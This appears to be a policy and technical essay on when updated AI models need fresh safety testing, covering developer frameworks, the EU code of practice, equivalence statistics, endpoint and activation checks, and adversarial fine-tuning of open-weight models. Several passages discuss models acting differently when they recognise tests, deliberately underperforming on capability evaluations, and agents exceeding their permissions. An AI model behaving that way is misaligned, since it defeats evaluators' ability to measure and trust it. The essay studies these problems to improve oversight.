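OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. But most of the rules above might not have required a new assessment of that update, because it made the model more flattering but not much more capable. The code might have required one, because it counts changes in propensities, and Samwald and colleagues tell companies to consider public mental health when they look for risks. However, a company would first have had to identify harm to users' mental health as a systemic risk of the model.

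### Who decides what is material?

The most common objection to these rules is that developers apply them to themselves. OpenAI sends unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders. Senior management can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, though a board committee oversees those decisions. frontierrisk finds that Google DeepMind's framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

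Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its policy, but the review covers procedure, not whether the company's judgements were right. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust that oversees the company requests it, or if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

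Under Measure 7.6, a company assesses itself and must act when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed, but a company that tests less will usually find fewer grounds. Samwald and colleagues try to counter this by requiring regular light tests and monitoring after release. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

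But companies don't have to provide this access, or get an outside evaluation before release, for a model they consider similarly safe or safer. A company can therefore exclude the people best placed to show that its judgement is wrong. The main remaining check is that the company must justify its claim to the AI Office.

The developers' main reply is that fixed criteria work badly while the science is young. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic's first policy specified particular tests in advance, and the company came to believe that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. The policy also required new tests every three months, which Anthropic says led its staff to run frequent tests rather than thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) admits it finished one round three days late, and says the extra time produced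 better results.

This is a good argument against rigid schedules and lists of tests, but a weaker one for giving the developer the final say, because an outside body could use flexible criteria too. Anthropic largely accepts this. It writes in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so outside oversight wouldn't require a new one for every release.

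In Europe the AI Office could play this role, if it has enough qualified people. When the code came out, its chairs called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, in a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They praised the existing staff but warned that, because of constant urgent deadlines, nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. When they drafted the chapter, they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. With so few to supervise, officials could plausibly question a company's claim that an update is immaterial, but with many more they would probably have to take most such claims on trust.

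Before release, each company lists the conditions under which it would test again, and this list is the code's best protection against convenient judgements. If the developer had promised in Larch's report to reassess whenever the biology score passed 40, or whenever customers could buy a larger reasoning budget than the testers had used, it could hardly have called the week 6 changes immaterial. The AI Office sees these conditions, but the public usually doesn't. Companies have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the conditions.

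## How can one measure whether two versions differ?

To show that two versions of a model behave alike, a tester has to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough evidence to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference in a small test is much easier, but it doesn't justify concluding that nothing has changed, because a weak enough test will show no difference between almost any two models. Accepting that conclusion would also make conditions on scores from lightweight benchmarks, like the European code's, very easy to meet.

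### "No significant difference"

Suppose Larch's developer repeats the biology test after the extra training in week 2, and the score rises from 31 to 40 out of 100. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.067

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 22. It includes zero, so the rise is not statistically significant. But the test hasn't ruled out a gain of 22 points, which would take Larch past the threshold of 50.

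An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that the versions are equivalent. Singh (2026) explains in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that the tester first chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable difference. The tester then assumes that the versions differ by at least m and uses the data to try to reject that assumption. Usually, the versions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. For a dangerous capability, only an increase matters, so the upper end of the interval only needs to be below m.

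Choosing the margin, m, requires a judgement about harm. Larch scored 19 points below its threshold, so a margin of 10 might be defensible, but a model that scored 45 would need a much smaller one. The tester has to choose m before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always find a margin that the model passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated afterwards as showing only which effects the data exclude.

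A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested whether AI models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 models in the analysis passed the test.

Developers rarely use such tests. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public test records. With a margin of 2 points, roughly 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones were too imprecise to show either equivalence or a difference.

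### How many trials it takes

To detect a difference d between two success rates, a tester needs about this many trials of each version:

n = 2p(1 − p) × [(1.96 + 0.84) / d]²

Here p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a change from 50% to 55%, p is 0.525 and d is 0.05, so each version needs about 1,570 trials. With only 100 problems per version, a rise from 31 would have to be nearly 20 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, and that is about the distance to Larch's threshold.

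Giving both versions the same questions helps a great deal, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. The number required then depends on the share of questions whose outcome changes, which Singh writes as p_d:

n = p_d × [(1.645 + 0.842) / m]²

| Largest acceptable rise | 5% of outcomes change | 12% change | 24% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 31 questions | 75 | 149 |
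| 5 points | 124 | 297 | 594 |
| 2 points | 773 | 1,855 | 3,710 |

These figures give 80% power to rule out a rise when the true difference is zero. Singh uses the same formula to rule out both a rise and a fall, which takes about 39% more questions for the same power. The number of questions needed also grows quickly if the model has improved a little. If Larch had gained 5 points, a 10-point margin would leave only 5 points to spare, so the developer would need as many questions as for a 5-point margin with no true change.

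Suppose Larch's rise from 31 to 40 consisted of 16 newly solved problems and 7 newly failed ones. The 90% interval for the change would then extend up to about 17 points, compared with 20 if the developer ignored the pairing. That is still above a margin of 10, so the developer would have to test more or accept that the old result might no longer hold. Repeating the same 100 problems many times would measure performance on those problems more precisely, but the developer would learn little about performance on other biology problems.

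Measuring rare behaviours takes far more trials. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 300 gives p ≈ 1%, so a perfect record over 300 trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day across a million daily conversations. Larch exceeded its permissions in 0.4% of office tasks, and a test of 300 such tasks would show no cases about 30% of the time. Detecting a doubling of the rate, to 0.8%, would take about 5,850 tasks per version.

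### Fixed questions, changed answers

Software developers keep a *regression set*, a fixed collection of cases that they rerun after every change. With a language model, it helps to count how many outcomes changed as well as compare the totals, because gains and losses can cancel. In Singh's collection, 145 comparisons showed the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of them the compressed model got a different set of questions right.

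A changed outcome can also be due to chance, since the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. To separate real changes from chance, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels at random, they almost never found any reliable changes.

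| Upgrade and subject | Change in score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, performance changed reliably on between 12% and 24% of questions. A developer who saw only the 7.3-point gain in mathematics would not know that the new model had become clearly worse at 6% of the problems. Safety testers worry more that a lower overall score can hide new abilities.

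Testing each question once is a poor way to find these changes. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of small open models, with ten attempts at each of 2,000 questions. Overall scores rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points, but results changed on 21% and 28% of the questions. For the pair that Cacioli also tested with one attempt per question, the single attempts missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were not reliable. Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in law, economics and psychology but got worse at physics, so a developer worried about biology should compare biology scores separately.

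The scoring has to stay the same too. Sol's 3.9-point drop in instruction-following shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a scoring rule that ignored differences in format. Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's unchanged output, and the model's mathematics score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. When an AI model does the grading, an update to the grader can look like a change in the model under test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the grader shifted essay scores by two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria.

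Regression sets also become less useful over time. When Xu and Wu tried samples from several popular benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, at most 27% of the questions gave mixed results for any of the three models. The models nearly always passed or nearly always failed the rest, so those questions could reveal only very large changes. There is also no dependable shortcut for finding the cases that an update made worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several possible signals, including how far a model's answers or internal representations had moved, and none worked universally.

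### Is this the same model?

Some tests check only whether an endpoint (the address through which customers' software reaches a model) is serving the intended model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to an endpoint and to a reference copy of the model. They measured how often two answers to a prompt had the same text at the same position. If both sets of answers come from one model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers from the same set.

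The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and fine-tuning, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. But the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy changed on a programming test, so it is a poor measure of whether a change matters.

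Later methods are much cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent endpoints the single letter "x" and tracked the probabilities of the next token. This method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, disclosed the probabilities.

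Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoided this by looking for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely. Even a slight change to the weights tends to make one token clearly more likely, so an endpoint that used to alternate between two answers starts giving only one. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host had replaced a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with a different one twice the size, as its public log confirmed.

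This sensitivity is a drawback when looking for material changes, because an honest host's choice of settings can also set off an alarm. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for such variation and looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write under any reasonable settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, in 13 of the 16 cases tested. Gao and colleagues' test, recalibrated to tolerate the same variation, had no power to detect this. *API-TAIL* also had no power in one of the other three cases, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model.

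Endpoint tests could still help customers check that they are using the model described in a system card. Testers could record reference answers from the assessed model and compare the released model's answers with them. A mismatch would show that something had changed, and the developer would have to explain what.

### Comparing the insides

Anyone with access to the weights can also compare the two versions' activations. Messenger's detector uses 16 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse. In less than a minute, it measures how far apart the model's activations are for the harmful and harmless requests, and it passes the model if the gap exceeds 3.5 standard deviations.

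Messenger tested the detector on each of 14 models in turn, using the other 13 to set the thresholds. It classified ten of the 14 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 92%, and calling every model intact would have scored 50%. One of the four errors was arguably correct, because the detector flagged a Mistral model that counted as safety-trained but complied with 95% of harmful requests.

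Two of the errors were real misses, since both models complied with nearly every request. A second check caught one of them by comparing the direction that separates the two kinds of request with the corresponding direction in a trusted original. The other was the fine-tuned model whose internal structure had stayed almost intact, and it passed both checks.

Just before a model writes the first word of its answer, Prosvirnin and colleagues estimate which words it is ready to use at each layer and count those related to danger or refusal. They then calculate the chance that a dangerous request yields a higher count than a harmless request that sounds alarming. A result of 50% would mean that the model doesn't distinguish between them. The method needs no grader or written answers, but a model can detect that a request is dangerous and still help with it.

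### Finding what a fine-tune changed

Once a tester knows that behaviour has changed, comparing the two versions can help locate the cause. Ciaperoni and colleagues studied a case using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. They fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice and a second, as a placebo, on good medical advice with the same training settings. The original model recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 emergencies. After training on the bad advice, the rate fell (95% confidence interval for the drop: 8.6 to 29 percentage points).

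The change in the placebo, the copy trained on good advice, was not statistically significant. The study treated this as evidence that the bad advice caused the other copy's fall, which is reasonable because the two copies plainly moved differently. But the placebo's interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, and the study's threshold for a behavioural shift was 10 points, so the test doesn't show that training on good advice left the behaviour unchanged.

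They then compared the activations of the original and the badly trained copy layer by layer, and found the largest difference in the third-to-last layer. Replacing that layer's activations in the badly trained copy with those from the original raised recommendations of urgent care by 11.8 points. The opposite swap lowered the original's rate by 18.3 points, while replacing an early layer had no significant effect. These swaps are much better evidence that the layer contributes to the change in recommendations than the difference in activations alone.

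They also traced one bad answer to similar training examples, including one that described heart attack symptoms and advised the patient to relax. A developer could use such a finding to remove the faulty data. Examining only the fine-tuned model would have missed part of the change. Of the 20 internal features whose activity had changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features.

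Ciaperoni and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 14 billion weights, though the analysis took more computation for larger models. The method also requires the tester to know which behaviour to investigate, so it is more useful for diagnosing a known problem than for finding a new one.

### Screening for dangerous capabilities

A full assessment of a dangerous capability can take experts weeks, so developers need a quick way to decide when to repeat one. A regression set is the only one of these methods that measures what a model can do. An endpoint test would flag nearly every change Larch's developer made, including the harmless ones. Activation detectors like Messenger's are designed to detect damage to safety training, so they could miss a large improvement in biology that left the model's refusals intact.

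A useful screen would put hard questions from the dangerous field to helpful-only copies of both versions, with the same tools and reasoning budget. The developer would set the largest acceptable rise in score beforehand and start a full assessment unless the results ruled out a larger one. An inconclusive result would lead to more testing, whereas under an ordinary significance test the developer could carry on.

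Short questions are less suitable for measuring performance on long tasks, where small gains in reliability add up. A developer would need to test about 4,700 steps per version to detect a fall in the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5%. In a 100-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 37% to 61%, which the developer could detect with about 65 full attempts per version. Full attempts do not reduce the total number of steps, but they show whether the model can recover from its mistakes.

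Even a good screen can support carrying over the expert result only if its questions test the abilities that made the difference in the expert study. Repeating the full study may not settle whether the versions differ, either. With 50 volunteers using each version, it would have 80% power only to detect differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Experts can notice a new kind of help that no benchmark measures, but a study of that size can't show that two versions are nearly the same.

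### When one version recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If the newer version recognises tests more often, the comparison is biased, and more trials won't correct it.

A model might misbehave in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If the new version recognises 60%, its measured rate is 4.6%, although its behaviour in real use is no better. If the new version instead misbehaved in 18% of tasks it takes to be real, its measured rate would be 7.8%, and a large, careful equivalence test would find the two versions practically the same.

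Capability comparisons can go wrong in a similar way if a model deliberately does badly on tests it recognises as measuring dangerous capabilities. A higher score would still be good evidence of a gain, but the score could stay the same even if the model had become more capable.

The most direct remedy is to suppress the models' recognition that they are being tested by altering both versions' activations before comparing them, using the method that Anthropic researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers without access to the activations can build tasks from real conversations and report how often each version's output mentions being tested. If such mentions are much more common in the newer version, testers shouldn't treat a fall in misbehaviour as an improvement, or an unchanged rate as evidence that the old result still applies.

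## Can tests cover later changes in advance?

Tests can cover many later changes in advance if they measure how capable a model could become and the result is well below the developer's threshold. They are much less useful for predicting how later versions will tend to behave.

A developer could test the most dangerous version that it expects to make, or expects others to make. If that version would be safe enough to release, weaker versions should be too, and the developer can release them without repeating the expensive studies.

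### Testing the edge of a range

In week 1, Larch's developer could have listed the changes it might make over the next few months and built a test version that included them all.

| What might change | What the developer tests in week 1 | When a later version stays inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A helpful-only version | Always, for capability |
| Further training | The same version, fine-tuned to be good at biology | Its score on a quick biology screen is no higher than the test version's |
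| Reasoning budget | 256,000 tokens | The budget is no larger |
| Tools | Web search, a tool for running code, DNA design software | It has no other kind of tool |

The developer needs to test these changes together. Suppose the extra training, the larger budget and the code tool would each raise Larch's biology score from 31 to 39, well below the threshold of 50. Together, they could raise it to 55.

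With this test, the developer would have learned in week 1 that its planned product would cross the threshold, and would have had five weeks to build stronger protections. If the test version had scored 40 instead, the developer could have made all six weeks' changes without another full biology study. It would still have needed the quick screen after week 2, because nobody can tell from the training data how much a model has learned.

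The European code of practice (Samwald et al.) already requires much of this. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and the listed methods include fine-tuning.

The argument for testing a range of variants is strongest for models with published weights, because other people will change them and the developer can't retest the results. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to consider a distribution of later variants, including fine-tuned, compressed, distilled and merged ones. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

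### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The best-known test of this kind concerns gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing should include a "reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could modify a model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to remove the larger gpt-oss model's refusals. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology using a web browser, and another at hacking using a command line.

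On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the experts, who scored about 20%.

The biology version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It was about as good as o3 on average on outside tests by SecureBio. The hacking training barely helped, and no version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss, like o3, was below the High threshold, even after this training. OpenAI then released the weights.

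The tests ran on a near-final snapshot that differed slightly from the released model. This matters less than usual here because the study examined what a model could become after substantial retraining, which should also cover a small difference between snapshots.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, by its own count. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the modified model was weaker than o3, but without the thresholds they can't calculate how far below High capability it was.

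The range of model versions tested also left out some plausible ones because it was based on an imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data, better scaffolds or further pre-training might have produced a stronger model.

The weak hacking result may also be less informative about later versions than it seems. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Later training on long tasks could fix these even if it didn't involve hacking. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, gained almost 15 points on command-line work from training on general programming tasks. Testing a model fine-tuned for one dangerous field can therefore underestimate what broader training would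 do.

### What has followed in 2026

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. It also notes that there is no agreed way to run such tests. Even a simple fine-tuning attack can vary in learning rate, length and training algorithm, and the result may depend on these choices.

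In November, Tse and colleagues called such tests a necessary step for open-weight releases but did not treat them as a complete substitute for retesting. They also want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release method.

Another approach is to ask whether a model adds to the danger from models that people can already download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this standard, called *marginal risk*, to Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The company compared Beam's biology abilities with those of 12 other open models. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning that Beam would not materially expand these threats relative to comparable open models.

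A relative finding like this could remain valid after some later changes that would invalidate an absolute one. A better fine-tuning method, for example, would probably improve Beam's rivals too, leaving the comparison much as it was. But the baseline changes with every release, so small increases in risk can add up. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

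Beam also shows why a ceiling measured today may not last. Its abilities were still improving, with no sign of levelling off, when Reflection AI stopped its reinforcement learning. That training took about 7 million processor-hours, which few outsiders could match, but a well-funded company could continue the training from there.

### How large should the margin be?

A developer can also leave room for changes it hasn't tested by requiring the score to be well below the threshold. Under the code, this *safety margin* must account for improvements in capability after the assessment, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that might fail. The code doesn't give a figure for the margin.

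METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based on an earlier draft of the code, suggests basing the margin on how accurate past evaluations were and widening it for more severe risks. A developer whose last ten models gained between 3 and 14 points in the six months after testing might allow 14 points for the next one.

Larch's margin of 19 points looks generous, but it isn't. The larger gains in the programming studies were up to about 15 points. With only 100 problems, chance could also easily make the measured score 8 points too low (1.645 standard errors). Adding both allowances to the score gives

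31 + 15 + 8 = 54

which is above the threshold of 50. Testing on 400 problems would halve the allowance for chance and bring the total down to about 50. Adding the allowances is cautious, since both are unlikely to be needed in full, but this calculation leaves out the larger reasoning budget and the new tool altogether.

A developer that tests the edge of the range directly can use a smaller margin. If testers have fine-tuned Larch for biology and given it the tools, the margin only has to cover what they missed.

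### Saying in advance what would void the argument

The code already requires each company to list the conditions that would void its justification. The company must also describe the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. A company that does both carefully has to describe a range of later versions and state how far its evidence applies to them.

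The conditions are useful only if someone can check whether they have been met. Besides a score and a reasoning budget, Larch's developer could name a tool that controls laboratory equipment, or an outside event, such as the publication of a training method that raises similar models' biology scores by 10 points. "A significant increase in capability" would be a poor condition, because the developer could argue after every update about whether it had been met.

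Two other sets of rules let companies settle future changes in advance. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on the market. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The article doesn't apply to general-purpose models such as Larch.

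The US FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. It can then make those changes without asking the FDA again, provided it follows the plan.

The FDA's plans let a maker skip a new application, but it still has to test each change and show that it meets the standards in the plan. The plans also suit products with a narrow purpose. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans can promise to retrain it on new scans and release it only if it misses no more tumours than before. Nobody can write such a short list of standards for a model that does almost anything its users ask. The FDA also reviews a plan before the maker can use it, but the code leaves each developer to write its own conditions and report them.

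### Why propensities have no useful ceiling

A developer can estimate the limit of a model's abilities by training and equipping it as well as possible, but can learn very little about its propensities this way. Training on a few thousand bad examples can make a well-behaved model broadly misaligned, so the worst version anyone could make will always fail the test. The developer needs to know how the versions it is likely to make will behave.

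A developer could test a sample of possible later changes. Suppose it trains ten versions of Larch with slightly different data and all ten behave well. If the next version comes from the same process, the chance that it behaves badly could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for a test with no failures. If the developer also changes the rewards, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the ten results are even weaker evidence about the next version.

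A capability ceiling doesn't cover safeguards either, if the release depends on them.

Defenders of testing in advance can accept all this and propose repeating only some of the tests. After each change, the developer would repeat the fairly cheap tests of propensities and refusals, but would rely on the capability ceiling instead of repeating the expensive studies with human volunteers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such studies may be most useful when run periodically to assess overall risk, with the results then applied to representative models.

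A developer can also prepare for unforeseen changes by treating anything not on its list as outside the range, so that a new kind of tool leads to new tests by default. This protects against changes the developer recognises as new, but not against an ordinary-looking week of training that has an unexpected effect, so the quick screen is still necessary.

### When the margin runs out

Testing in advance saves the most work when a model is far below its threshold. If each new version of Larch gained 6 points, a score of 31 would leave room for three more versions, but a score of 45 would leave room for none.

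OpenAI's models have already used up this room below the next threshold for hacking ability. In July 2026, the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in hacking, one level below Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, in August because it could not rule out the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3, eight weeks after Sol's system card. Astra had no higher threshold to stay below, so the case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards.

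Developers can prepare for later changes by treating a model as having crossed a threshold before they are sure it has. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some install safeguards meant to suffice for any capability result they consider possible, then continue testing during a limited release. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both hacking and biology, including Luna, the cheapest, so a modest gain in Luna's biology score would not have moved it into a higher category.

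This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about capability, but it makes the release depend on safeguards, which later training, compression or a new product can weaken. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. Astra already had the highest possible capability rating, but that rating does not measure how often an agent will exceed its permissions, and an agent that works all day has many more chances to do so than a chatbot does.
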